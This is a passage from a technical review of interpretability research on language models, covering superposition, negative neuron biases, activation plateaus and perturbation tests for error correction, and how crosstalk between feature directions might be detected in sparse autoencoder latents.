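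Their other evidence for superposition in early layers comes from compound words such as "social security", whose tokens mean something different together than apart. Earlier work had suggested that early layers combine such tokens into meaningful units, and there are far more possible combinations than neurons. For each of 21 compounds, Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 short texts ending in the compound and 8,000 ending in a pair with only one of its words in the right place. They then looked for neurons that distinguished the two groups.

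Many single neurons picked out a particular phrase almost perfectly in a narrower range of text, but in a wider range they also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to "social security", though some unrelated phrases activated individual neurons more strongly than "social security" did. The sum of the three neurons' activations still separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

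As a made-up example, suppose that each of the three neurons outputs 1 for "social security" and up to 1.5 for other phrases, and that no other phrase activates more than one of them. Their outputs add up to 3 for "social security" and at most 1.5 for anything else, so a later neuron that sums them and has a threshold of 2 would detect the phrase without errors. Compound words suit this scheme because only one two-token phrase can end at a given token.

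The compound-word results are good evidence that several neurons together can identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. The results don't show that negative biases make this possible, because Gurnee and colleagues didn't change the biases or measure the crosstalk each neuron receives. They also note that something other than superposition could explain the weights and biases. Their circle construction has one output neuron per feature, so it describes overlap in the residual stream rather than several features sharing a neuron.

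### Negative biases without overlap

Combining two tokens requires a negative bias even if their directions are orthogonal. If $x$ and $y$ are 1 when "social" and "security" are present and 0 otherwise, the neuron

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1)$$

outputs 1 for the pair and 0 for either word alone. Gurnee and colleagues mention this use of a bias themselves. If the main job of early layers is to combine tokens, many of their neurons would need negative biases without any interference. This undermines the argument from biases to superposition in exactly the layers where the biases are most negative.

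The shape of the activation function may also cause large negative biases. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU that still outputs −0.16 at an input of −1 and gets close to zero only around −3. Multiplying the weights and the bias by the same factor makes the cutoff sharper, so a neuron may have large weights and a large negative bias simply because its function requires a sharp cutoff.

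Later evidence also complicates the link between negative biases and neurons that respond to several features. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for neurons whose activity over 100 million tokens closely matched that of neurons in models trained from different random seeds. In GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M, 1–5% of neurons met this criterion. These neurons typically had large weights and large negative biases compared with others in the same layer. They were usually off but occasionally very active, as expected of a neuron that detects a single feature. The total inputs to the remaining neurons were roughly Gaussian.

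Similarly, in the toy networks in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), neurons with negative biases responded to one feature each, while neurons with positive biases responded to several. Starting training with negative biases and using weight decay reliably produced networks in which most neurons responded to one feature each. The relationship is more than a correlation, since changing the starting bias changed what the neurons learned.

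The 2024 study compared neurons within a layer, whereas the 2023 one compared layers, so these results neither contradict nor replicate the early-layer pattern in Pythia. But a negative bias now seems a poor sign that a neuron itself responds to several features. It could still be a sign that features overlap in the residual stream, because a neuron that detects one feature needs a threshold to ignore the others that overlap with it. The universal neurons may also be less specific than they look. Many have near-duplicates, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these may respond to the same common feature while each also responds to different rare ones.

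To separate the possible causes, researchers could raise a neuron's bias slightly and see which new inputs activate it. If the bias of the "social security" neuron rises from −1 to −0.5, either word alone will activate it. If the bias mainly filters crosstalk, the new activations should come from texts that contain neither word. In the earlier example of a single-feature detector, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would make the neuron respond to about 3.5% of inputs without the feature. Some of these inputs might contain another feature that the neuron also detects, so researchers would need to check them for known features whose directions overlap with the neuron's weights.

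Another approach would be to train networks of different widths on data with known features. As width increases, the directions can become orthogonal, so a bias that filters crosstalk should shrink towards zero, while a bias that requires two words to both be present should remain. Neither language-model study ran such a test, so their biases are consistent with suppression of crosstalk but only weak evidence for it.

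*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* showed, using a Wikipedia autoencoder, that a bias can filter crosstalk even when the overlap between feature directions isn't harmful on average.

### Models without bias terms

The Llama, Gemma and Qwen models in the earlier sections have no biases in their MLP layers, so the Pythia measurement can't be repeated on them. Their neurons could still have thresholds, because a constant part of the activation can do the work of a bias. If $\mu$ is the average activation and $\tilde h$ is the rest, then

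$$w \cdot h = w \cdot \tilde h + w \cdot \mu$$

and a neuron whose weights point partly against $\mu$ has an effective bias of $w \cdot \mu$. Activations in several Qwen models do share a large component, as the cosine similarities above 0.90 between unrelated questions showed. But this only shows that a suitable constant exists. To find out whether neurons use it as a threshold, one would have to measure $w \cdot \mu$ for each neuron and test what happens when $\mu$ is missing from its input. The same calculation matters for older models such as GPT-2, where the normalisation step before each MLP layer adds a learned constant vector. Measurements of the explicit bias alone can miss this contribution.

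Unlike the threshold set by an explicit bias after normalisation, this kind of threshold doesn't rise with the number of active features. Rescaling the activation changes $w \cdot \tilde h$ and $w \cdot \mu$ by the same factor, so it can't change whether their sum is positive.

Negative input weights can also keep a neuron off, but only when particular features are present. *JoMA* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a mathematical study of how transformers learn, derives an example for neurons without a bias parameter. The current token's vector is part of the neuron's input, so a negative weight along that vector acts as a bias for that token alone. The neuron then activates only if earlier tokens contribute enough positive input to overcome it. One neuron can store several such patterns. In small Pythia models, Tian and colleagues found single neurons that responded to unrelated phrases,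 such as "Every morning" and "In the realm of physics".

The derivation assumes that token vectors are exactly orthogonal, so it is another case of a threshold that doesn't come from overlap. Pythia's neurons have explicit biases, so the Pythia examples are also not evidence that the weights replaced missing ones. A later section covers inhibition in a one-layer transformer that has no biases.

The MLP layers of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use gated units, which multiply two readings of the same activation:

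$$\sigma(g \cdot h)\,(u \cdot h)$$

Here $g$ and $u$ are two weight vectors, and $\sigma$ is a smooth function similar to a ReLU. If we treat $\sigma$ as a ReLU, a feature that gives both readings a value of 1 at full strength produces an output of 1. If crosstalk has a typical size of 0.11 in each reading, the product of two crosstalk readings is typically only about 0.012. Multiplication therefore suppresses small readings without any bias, although it also reduces a feature at half strength to a quarter. This argument assumes that $g$ and $u$ read the same feature. In a trained model they may read different ones, and the unit would then act more like the "social security" neuron.

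Very large activations are the best-supported substitute for biases, but the evidence concerns attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), earlier work found that a few activations are far larger than the rest. These activations appear in a few fixed coordinates at particular types of token, and stay nearly constant through most of the intermediate layers. Attention concentrates on the tokens where they occur.

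Such a token can set a threshold because an attention head's weights must add up to 1. The head gives each token a score and divides its attention in proportion to the exponentials of the scores. Suppose the first token scores 8 and 100 others score 0. The first token then receives 97% of the attention. If one of the others scores 5 instead, it receives only about 5%, but if it scores 10, it receives 88%. If the first token contributes almost nothing to the head's output, the head is effectively off until some other token scores above about 8.

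In one of the GPT-2 medium models that Gurnee and colleagues studied in 2024, the first token contributed little. For the median head, the vector it supplied was 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. They also identified neurons that seem to adjust this threshold. When they removed the positive output of one neuron in layer 4 from the input of a head in layer 5, the head paid less attention to the first token and its output grew.

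*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) tests this more directly by comparing three GPT-2 models: a standard one, one with an extra token at the start of every text, and one with explicit bias terms in attention. All three performed equally well at the end of training, but only the model with attention biases didn't develop very large activations. This is strong evidence that these activations act as a bias in attention. It isn't evidence that they replace missing biases in MLP layers, since the standard GPT-2 has MLP biases and still developed the large activations. Nor does it show that attention needs these biases because features overlap. Even if all feature directions were orthogonal, a head would still have to put its attention somewhere when no token is relevant.

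### Thresholds in sparse autoencoders

The encoder biases of an SAE also act as thresholds, but they are parameters of the SAE, not of the language model. Training an SAE with a different sparsity setting changes these biases without changing the model.

An SAE can need a threshold even when the features are orthogonal. Suppose it reads a feature of strength $x$ along a unit direction, and its training minimises the squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the latent's activation $a$:

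$$(x - a)^2 + \lambda a$$

The best activation is $a = x - \lambda/2$ when $x$ is above $\lambda/2$ and zero otherwise, which is a ReLU with a bias of $-\lambda/2$. Doubling the penalty doubles the threshold, even though there is no crosstalk.

A JumpReLU SAE sets readings below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged, so it avoids the shrinkage that a negative bias causes. With a threshold of 0.5, it outputs 0.9 for a reading of 0.9, whereas a ReLU with a bias of −0.5 outputs 0.4. A TopK SAE has no fixed threshold, because a latent activates only if its reading is among the k highest for that input.

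Overlap between feature directions in the model can still affect these thresholds, since the SAE has to separate features from the crosstalk in its own readings. To estimate this effect, one could train the same SAE on artificial activations with orthogonal directions but the same feature frequencies, strengths and correlations, and compare the thresholds. Even a clear difference would show only that the SAE filters crosstalk, not that the language model does, because the model doesn't use the SAE's encoder when it processes text.

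## Perturbation tests for error correction

Negative biases could serve many purposes, so their presence does not show that a model removes crosstalk. A more direct test is to disturb an activation slightly and measure how much the activations in later layers change. Language models are fairly insensitive to small disturbances, though slightly more sensitive to those along likely feature directions than to those along mixtures of these directions. This fits the idea that models correct errors caused by crosstalk, but the effect is small and other kinds of robustness could produce it.

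### Why errors could accumulate

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed networks that compute with overlapping features instead of only storing them. In their main example, one layer computes whether both features in each pair are present. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features, and a bias of −1 keeps it off unless at least two of them are active. The reading for "A and B" is the average output of the neurons that connect to both. Suppose 100 neurons connect to both A and B, and 3 of those also connect to C. A text with A and C but not B then gives a reading of 0.03 instead of 0.

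An error of 0.03 does little harm in one layer. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a single layer needs to get all such pairs right, but its units output exactly 0 or 1, so small errors disappear. ReLU neurons pass part of the error on to the next layer. If every layer tripled the error in its input, an error of 0.01 would reach 0.81 after four layers.

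Hänni and colleagues avoid this by following each computing layer with an error-correction layer that reproduces the same features with much less interference. With these extra layers, a network of width $d$ can compute with roughly $d^{1.5}$ features through many layers, and it fails on only a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. The proof shows that error correction is enough to make their design work, but other networks that compute in superposition may not need it.

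For a feature that is either present or absent, correction amounts to rounding. If $r$ is the reading, then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2r - \tfrac12) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2r - \tfrac32)$$

is 0 for any reading up to ¼ and 1 for any reading from ¾ upwards. Unlike a single threshold, this also removes crosstalk from the readings of active features. It takes two neurons per feature, which a network with more features than neurons can't afford, so the correction layer in Hänni and colleagues' design shares neurons between features. Rounding would also destroy information about features that vary continuously.

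If a model rounds in this way, its response to a disturbance should depend strongly on the disturbance's direction. Suppose 20 features are active at strength 1 along random directions, so the activation has a length of about 4.5. Rotating the activation by an angle $\alpha$ towards a random direction multiplies the active features' readings by $\cos\alpha$. The typical crosstalk stays the same because it depends only on the activation's length. A model that reads features with a threshold of ½ should therefore still read them correctly after a rotation of nearly 60 degrees. Rotating towards one inactive feature instead raises that feature's reading to $4.5\sin\alpha$, which passes ½ at about 6 degrees.

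### Activation plateaus

An activation plateau is a region around an activation within which changes barely affect later layers. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, found plateaus in GPT-2 small. They ran the model on 10-token pieces of web text, changed the residual stream at the last token after the first layer, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. When they rotated real activations in random directions, the predictions hardly changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations, drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions began to change immediately.

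They also reported that moving towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than moving towards an artificial one. They expected this because the difference between two real activations should involve relatively few features. However, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the comparison. A step from activation $x$ towards a target $y$ has the direction $y - x$, so it also removes part of $x$, and this alone has a large effect. When they instead used differences between two activations unrelated to $x$, the gap between real and artificial directions almost disappeared. Heimersheim added a note to the original report saying he was less confident in the earlier result.

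Plateaus also appear in models other than GPT-2. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues studied OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They moved the activation after the first layer in a straight line from its value on one prompt to its value on another, and measured how far the final-layer activation moved from its starting value. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the final-layer activation typically stayed near its starting value, jumped around the middle, and then levelled off. The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while untrained models responded almost linearly. For a few pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", even a trained model's response was close to linear. They interpret this as similar prompts sharing a stable region.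 They saw similar results in several other model families but not in Gemma.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for the source of the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus became flatter and their edges sharper with each additional layer between the perturbation and the measurement. Holding the MLP layers' outputs constant during the interpolation eliminated the plateaus, while doing the same to attention had little effect. A version of the model without its normalisation layers had almost identical plateaus. These results fit Hänni and colleagues' theory, which would predict that MLP layers gradually remove noise, but MLP layers could also make a model robust for reasons unrelated to crosstalk.

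Lawrence Chan, one of Hänni's coauthors, made this objection in a comment on Heimersheim and Mendel's report. A good model should give similar predictions for similar inputs, so its outputs can't be very sensitive to small changes around real activations. But it needn't behave consistently around artificial activations that real inputs never produce. If the model reads information along particular directions, it will also be more sensitive along those directions than along random ones, with or without superposition. Heimersheim agreed that the results don't show whether superposition is present, but replied that the model still needs some mechanism to shrink the disturbance, such as neurons with thresholds. That seems right, but such a mechanism could exist for reasons other than crosstalk.

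### Synthetic activations from SAE latents

If plateaus come from the removal of crosstalk between features, they should surround any activation made from a realistic number of features. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested this with activations built from SAE latents in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*. They took the active latents of a real activation, about 21 on average, and replaced each with another latent at the same strength. In one version, they chose replacements that were active about as often in text as the originals. In a more structured version, they instead chose replacements that reproduced the original latents' overlaps with the strongest latent.

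They tested the synthetic activations both as targets and as starting points. To test them as targets, they moved a real activation towards a synthetic one and recorded the distance at which the final layer's response rose most steeply. Typical activations at this layer have a length of about 56.

| Type of activation | Distance at steepest response, as a target | Plateau, as a starting point |
|---|---|---|
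| Real | 20.6 | Widest |
| Synthetic, matched for overlap | 21.7 | Similar to random |
| Synthetic, matched for frequency | 24.8 | Narrowest |
| Random, with matching mean and covariance | 26.2 | Similar to the overlap-matched type |

Overlap-matched activations behaved much like real ones when used as targets, but they were also closer to the starting points than the frequency-matched ones, which weakens this evidence. When Giglemiani and colleagues measured progress as a fraction of the total distance, the two synthetic types gave nearly equal results. The test also computes its directions by subtracting the original activation, which Lee and Heimersheim identified as a flaw.

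When used as starting points, neither type of synthetic activation had plateaus like those around real activations. SAE reconstructions of real activations did, so reconstruction error can't be the main reason the synthetic ones lacked them. Which latents occur together, and at what strengths, seems to matter. This is evidence against a simple account in which the model corrects errors in each feature separately, but only if SAE latents are close to the model's features. Latents active on the same real input had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, far above chance, so replacing them probably also changed the crosstalk.

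Giglemiani and colleagues also found that the change in predicted probabilities can show a plateau without any error correction. It starts flat and then rises suddenly even when one changes the last layer's activation, which no later layers can correct. They therefore relied on distances between final-layer activations. On this measure, the curve starts with a gentle slope instead of a flat line, so the model reduces small disturbances but doesn't remove them completely.

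### Feature directions and their mixtures

A plateau may end sooner in one direction just because the model is more sensitive to that direction. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) reports large differences in plateau length between directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Moving an activation along the direction from English to Mandarin ended the plateau at a much smaller angle than moving it along a random direction. Most SAE directions behaved like random ones.

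Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim designed a test that doesn't depend on how sensitive each direction is. If a model has a separate threshold for each feature, a disturbance split between two features should have to be larger to pass a threshold than one concentrated on either feature. In the earlier example with 20 active features, rotating towards one inactive feature passes its threshold at about 6 degrees, while rotating towards an equal mixture of two passes their thresholds only at about 9 degrees.

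Their main candidates for feature directions are contrastive directions, which are mean differences between activations on matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". There are 33 of these, covering 14 concepts such as wealth and tense, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. For each direction, they rotated the activation $a$ at layer 2 while keeping its length fixed:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos\alpha\; a + \sin\alpha\,\|a\|\,\hat d$$

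Here $\hat d$ is the part of the direction orthogonal to $a$, scaled to length one. Every direction therefore weakens the original activation by the same factor, which avoids the problem with the 2024 comparison. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim did this at the last token of 30 short web texts and measured the median change across texts at the second-to-last layer.

The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest angle at which this median change exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the maximum response of the less responsive one. They had first tried one threshold for all pairs, but the directions differed too much in sensitivity for that to work. They then rotated towards mixtures

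$$\hat d = \cos\varphi\;\hat d_1 + \sin\varphi\;\hat d_2$$

where $\varphi = 0$ gives the first direction alone, 90 degrees gives the second, and 45 degrees gives an equal mixture. Before mixing two directions, they made them exactly orthogonal. This distorts directions that overlap a lot, so they used only the 318 contrastive pairs with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.1.

If $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the plateau-breaking angles of the two directions alone, the angle $\alpha$ for a mixture should satisfy

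$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1$$

This equation describes a superellipse. In these rescaled coordinates, the curve is a circle when $p = 2$ and approaches a square as $p$ grows. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the angle for a range of mixtures and chose the $p$ that fitted best.

### Why the exponent matters

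The equation comes from a simple model of the response. If $v$ is the disturbance and $f_i$ are the feature directions, the response depends on

$$\sum_i w_i\,|f_i \cdot v|^p$$

where the weight $w_i$ is the model's sensitivity to feature $i$. Suppose there are two orthogonal features with equal weights. When $p = 2$, the sum is the squared length of the disturbance by Pythagoras' theorem, so its direction makes no difference. When $p = 4$, a disturbance of length 1 along one feature gives 1, while an equal mixture of both gives ½. As $p$ grows further, only the largest reading matters, as if each feature had its own sharp threshold.

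With an exponent of 2, the response also can't peak at many overlapping features at once. For three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, the squared readings of any unit disturbance add up to 1.5, so the response is the same in every direction. More generally, when $p = 2$ the sum is a quadratic form. In $d$ dimensions, a quadratic form is completely described by at most $d$ orthogonal axes, so it can't have a separate peak at each of many more than $d$ feature directions. Unequal weights don't help, because mixtures of the most sensitive features then produce larger responses than the least sensitive features do. An exponent above 2 removes this restriction.

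### Results in language models

The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B. Its last column converts each median exponent into the extra disturbance needed for an equal mixture, measured by $\sin\alpha$ and assuming both directions are equally sensitive.

| Type of direction | Mean exponent (95% interval) | Median | Extra disturbance for a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 4.6% |
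| SAE decoder vectors | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 3.1% |
| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 2.6% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.3% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | −0.5% |

The exponent for the wealth and gender pair was 2.40, so an equal mixture would need about 6% more disturbance than either direction alone. If each direction had its own sharp threshold, the mixture would need 41% more. The model is therefore only slightly more sensitive to contrastive directions than to their mixtures. The measured points typically lay within 2% of the fitted curve, which isn't much smaller than the effect, but the effect is consistent across hundreds of pairs.

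The random differences, introduced earlier as a baseline for probe directions, are the most useful control. They share the activations' covariance but have no intended meaning. Their exponent was close to 2, so covariance alone doesn't explain the contrastive result. The control is imperfect because it uses ordinary web text, while the contrastive prompts are specially written and include code and translations.

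The evidence for the other two types of candidate is weaker. MELBO searches for directions with a large effect on later layers, so it might favour directions where the response has an isolated peak, whether or not those directions are features. The interval for its exponent also nearly reaches 2. The SAE directions were the 33 most active latents in a sample of text, so they may not represent the whole dictionary. An exponent above 2 for SAE directions doesn't contradict their ordinary sensitivity in the earlier experiments, because the fit removes differences in overall sensitivity.

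The contrastive result is robust to changes in model and method. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated it in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families. In separate checks, they added the direction instead of rotating, changed both layers, halved and doubled the threshold, and used other measures of the response. They also tried other token positions and started from English and Chinese Wikipedia and from code. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 throughout. When they gradually rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0.

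### What a measured exponent can establish

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim think the exponent of 2.3 is probably too low, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. They tested this in an artificial network with 1,024 neurons and between 4,096 and 16,384 known features. The network removes noise from inputs with exactly two active features. The exponent was 3–3.4 along the true feature directions and 2.3–2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

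The method can therefore detect error correction where it exists. The artificial network can't show that error correction is the only cause of a high exponent, because its design makes it remove noise. Its neurons use $\tanh^3$, which is almost flat near zero and so suppresses small inputs. Each feature also has its own input coordinate, so the feature directions in the perturbed space are exactly orthogonal, unlike those in a language model's residual stream.

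This last difference matters because the superellipse equation leaves out all features except the two in the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim justify the omission by citing the small overlaps between features and the good fits, but thousands of small terms can add up. Suppose Gemma-2-9B had 32 random, equally weighted feature directions for each of its 3,584 dimensions, and the true exponent were 3. A disturbance along one feature would then contribute 1 to the sum through that feature and about 0.85 through all the others combined. The fitted exponent would be about 2.4, but the fitted curve would differ from the correct one by only about 0.2%, so a good fit can't rule out this error.

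In the same example, a true exponent of 2.3 would produce a fitted exponent of about 2.02, close to that of the random controls. Both the overlaps and the imperfect directions can therefore hide error correction. If the response model is right, they strengthen the case that the true exponent is higher than 2.3, but how much higher depends on the unknown number of features.

A high exponent also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. They now think an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient.

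### Separating crosstalk removal from other robustness

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim offer two other explanations for the plateaus. Models may have learned a general robustness to small changes, unrelated to crosstalk. Or real activations may occupy a curved, lower-dimensional region of the space, and later layers may return disturbed activations to it. They argue that even then, the exponents show that the model responds differently to the contrastive directions than to the controls.

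Returning activations to their normal range could also raise the exponent. The directions for Haskell and for Arabic each lead towards a kind of text found in the training data, but little real text combines the two. The model might respond readily to each direction and treat the mixture as noise. Wealth and gender are a better test because texts about poor women are common, and the exponent was still 2.40. Rotating towards a mixture of these directions also made the model write about a homeless woman, so it could use both concepts at once. Comparing exponents for many pairs of concepts that often occur together with exponents for pairs that rarely do would be more convincing than this one example.

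Synthetic activations could provide another test. A model that corrects each feature separately should have plateaus even around unusual combinations of features, while one that returns activations to their normal range should have plateaus only around realistic combinations. Giglemiani and colleagues' results favour the second possibility, but SAE latents may be too poor a substitute for features to settle this. Repeating the test in a network with known features would remove this uncertainty.

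A mechanism that exists only to remove crosstalk should disappear when a network has enough dimensions to give every feature an orthogonal direction, whereas general robustness should remain. The experiment proposed for negative biases, which uses networks of different widths, could test this by also measuring the networks' plateaus. If the plateaus were just as wide in networks whose features don't overlap, crosstalk would be a poor explanation for them.

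*Finding features in transformers* raises the question of how the response changes with the number of features disturbed at once. Under the response model, an equal mixture of $k$ equally sensitive, orthogonal features needs a disturbance $k^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as a single feature does. For 16 features, the disturbance must be 1.2 times as large if the exponent is 2.3, and four times as large if the features have sharp, separate thresholds. Testing 16 features would therefore give a much clearer signal than the 5% difference for pairs, although it couldn't by itself show why the thresholds exist.

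The most direct test would add a small amount of an inactive feature's direction to an activation, then measure that feature and the active ones after each MLP layer. If the model removes crosstalk, the false reading should shrink towards zero while the readings of the active features stay the same, and a larger added amount should persist. General robustness wouldn't require this difference between small and large readings of the same feature. The test would require knowing how the model itself reads each feature at every layer, which contrastive directions don't show.

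## Looking for interference in activations

If feature directions overlap, crosstalk should be present in ordinary activations, not only in those researchers have altered. Several published measurements could reflect this crosstalk, but all of them have other plausible explanations, mostly because nobody knows a language model's true features.

### What a direct observation would be

Observing interference directly means finding a nonzero reading for a feature that is absent from the input, and showing that the size of the reading can be predicted from the overlaps between that feature's direction and the directions of the active features.

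*Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) gives the simplest case, an activation $h = au + bv$ with unit directions $u$ and $v$. The reading along $u$ is $a + b(u \cdot v)$. When the first feature is absent, $a$ is zero, and the reading should grow linearly with $b$, with a slope equal to the overlap $u \cdot v$. At an overlap of 0.1, a second feature of strength 2 should produce a false reading of 0.2.

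With many features, a reading is the sum of the feature's own signal, crosstalk and an unexplained remainder, as in the formula from Shi and colleagues. If the feature is absent, its own signal is zero, so the whole reading is crosstalk or remainder. But the split depends on which features one assumes the model has. Take the earlier activation (0.6, 0.8), read along A's direction, (1, 0). The reading is 0.6 in every row of this table:

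| Assumed features | Strengths | The reading of 0.6 is |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, with B = (0.6, 0.8) | A = 0, B = 1 | crosstalk |
| A and C, with C = (0, 1) | A = 0.6, C = 0.8 | signal |
| A alone, known to be absent | A = 0 | remainder |

The text itself can rule out the second row if it clearly lacks A, but only if one already knows what A represents.

Using SAE latents as the features makes the split easy to compute but also easy to misinterpret. An SAE's reconstruction and its error add up exactly to the activation, so the crosstalk and the remainder always add up to the reading, however wrong the dictionary is. The overlaps predict the reading only if the remainder is small and the strengths are not computed from the activation they are meant to explain.

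### Inactive latents and reconstruction error

The most obvious substitute for the reading of an absent feature is the reading of an inactive SAE latent before its threshold. If $e_i$ is the latent's encoder vector, $d_j$ and $a_j$ are the decoder vectors and strengths of the active latents, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, this reading is

$$\sum_j a_j\,(e_i \cdot d_j) + e_i \cdot \varepsilon + b_i$$

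Anyone with the SAE can calculate each term. However, a ReLU turns readings of −0.1 and −5 into the same output of zero, so training does not directly push the readings of inactive latents close to zero. A large negative reading could therefore occur even if all the model's features were orthogonal. The model may also read the feature differently from the encoder, or not at all.

Reconstruction error is a worse substitute. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with 50 orthogonal features, an SAE with the correct directions had a large error when too few latents could be active, even though there was no crosstalk. When only one or two latents could be active, learned directions that looked almost nothing like the true ones gave a smaller error than the correct ones.

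Crosstalk can also occur without reconstruction error. In the first row of the table, B alone reconstructs the activation perfectly, but the reading along A is 0.6. A large reconstruction error might instead come from features missing from the dictionary, or from some part of the activation that isn't a sum of directions.

### Weak activations on unrelated text

Crosstalk from a few features is usually small, so it might appear as weak activations of a latent on text unrelated to its label. Such activations are common. In an SAE trained on a one-layer transformer, one latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the tokens in the data. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens that activated the latent strongly, but only 25% of those that barely activated it.

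The other 75% could be crosstalk. They are rare in absolute terms, because 81% of the tokens that activated the latent were Arabic. Even if the latent responded to every Arabic token, its false activations would occur on only about 3 in every 10,000 tokens. Gaussian crosstalk would exceed a threshold of 3.4 standard deviations about that often, so it could easily produce these activations, but so could several other things.

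One is a wrong label. The same SAE had a latent for DNA sequences that also responded to the punctuation after the 5 in "5'-TCT". The punctuation isn't DNA, but DNA normally follows it, and removing the latent made the model worse at predicting what came next. The apparent false positive was a correct activation for a slightly different feature, something like "DNA is here or about to start".

A model might also use weak activations to represent similarity or uncertainty. In an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge responded weakly to similar bridges and other tourist attractions. This pattern looks meaningful, but crosstalk could also produce it. The decoder vectors closest to this latent's were for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz, and crosstalk from those features would also cause weak activations on related text. If the SAE has mixed several features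 into one latent, weak activations could reflect that mixture even if the model represents the features separately.

Setting weak activations to zero can make latents more specific without adding much reconstruction error. We would expect this if many of the weak activations were crosstalk, but also if they were any other kind of noise. None of these examples tests whether overlaps with the active features predict when the weak activations occur, which would distinguish crosstalk from other explanations.

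Neurons that respond to unrelated things are even weaker evidence of interference. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons can respond this way when features are orthogonal but don't line up with individual neurons. For example, features with directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both activate the first of two neurons, although neither feature affects the reading of the other.

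### Latents that disappear when adjectives are added

Interference could also hide a feature that is present by pushing its reading below the threshold. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) looked for latents that disappear when a description becomes more specific. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so if an SAE lists an activation's properties, the latents active for "shovel" should also be active for "yellow shovel", along with some for "yellow".

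The experiment compared the latents active at a noun as up to five adjectives were added before it, one at a time. It used 200 such sequences, each starting with a noun in the sentence "This is a ...". Because the adjectives come before the noun, attention can carry information about them to the noun's position. The models were GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

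Typically, 20–60% of the latents active for the bare noun were inactive once it had adjectives. The share rose with the number of adjectives, although the first adjective usually had the largest effect. It also rose with depth, and with one adjective it levelled off at around 50% in the later layers.

Some of this loss would occur without interference. The GPT-2 dictionaries are TopK SAEs, so every newly active latent has to displace an old one, as Bolik and colleagues note. Adding an adjective also separates the noun from its article. In "This is a yellow shovel", "shovel" no longer comes straight after "a", so a latent for words that follow an article ought to switch off. This would help explain why the first adjective has the largest effect.

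Feature absorption might also explain the lost latents, since a latent for "yellow shovel" might replace the one for "shovel". Bolik and colleagues doubt that it is the main cause, because the Gemma SAEs, whose training is meant to reduce absorption, lost latents at broadly similar rates to the other SAEs. But those other SAEs belong to different language models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

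To see how the latents disappeared, they examined the readings before the threshold was applied. They counted a reading as near zero if its size was no more than the latent's learned threshold, or 0.1 for SAEs without one, and as negative if it was below that range. In Gemma 3 270M, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active earlier in the model's computation had near-zero readings at the noun, and few had negative ones. In Mistral, almost all were negative.

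These categories are too coarse to identify crosstalk. A latent counts as near zero whether it falls from just above its threshold to just below it or loses its signal completely. A small amount of crosstalk could cause the small drop but not the complete loss. The contrast with Mistral may also come partly from how "near zero" is defined. Mistral's SAE uses a plain ReLU, so an inactive latent's reading can't be positive, and only readings between −0.1 and 0 count as near zero. For the Gemma SAEs, readings between zero and the threshold also count.

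### Can adding other latents reproduce the loss?

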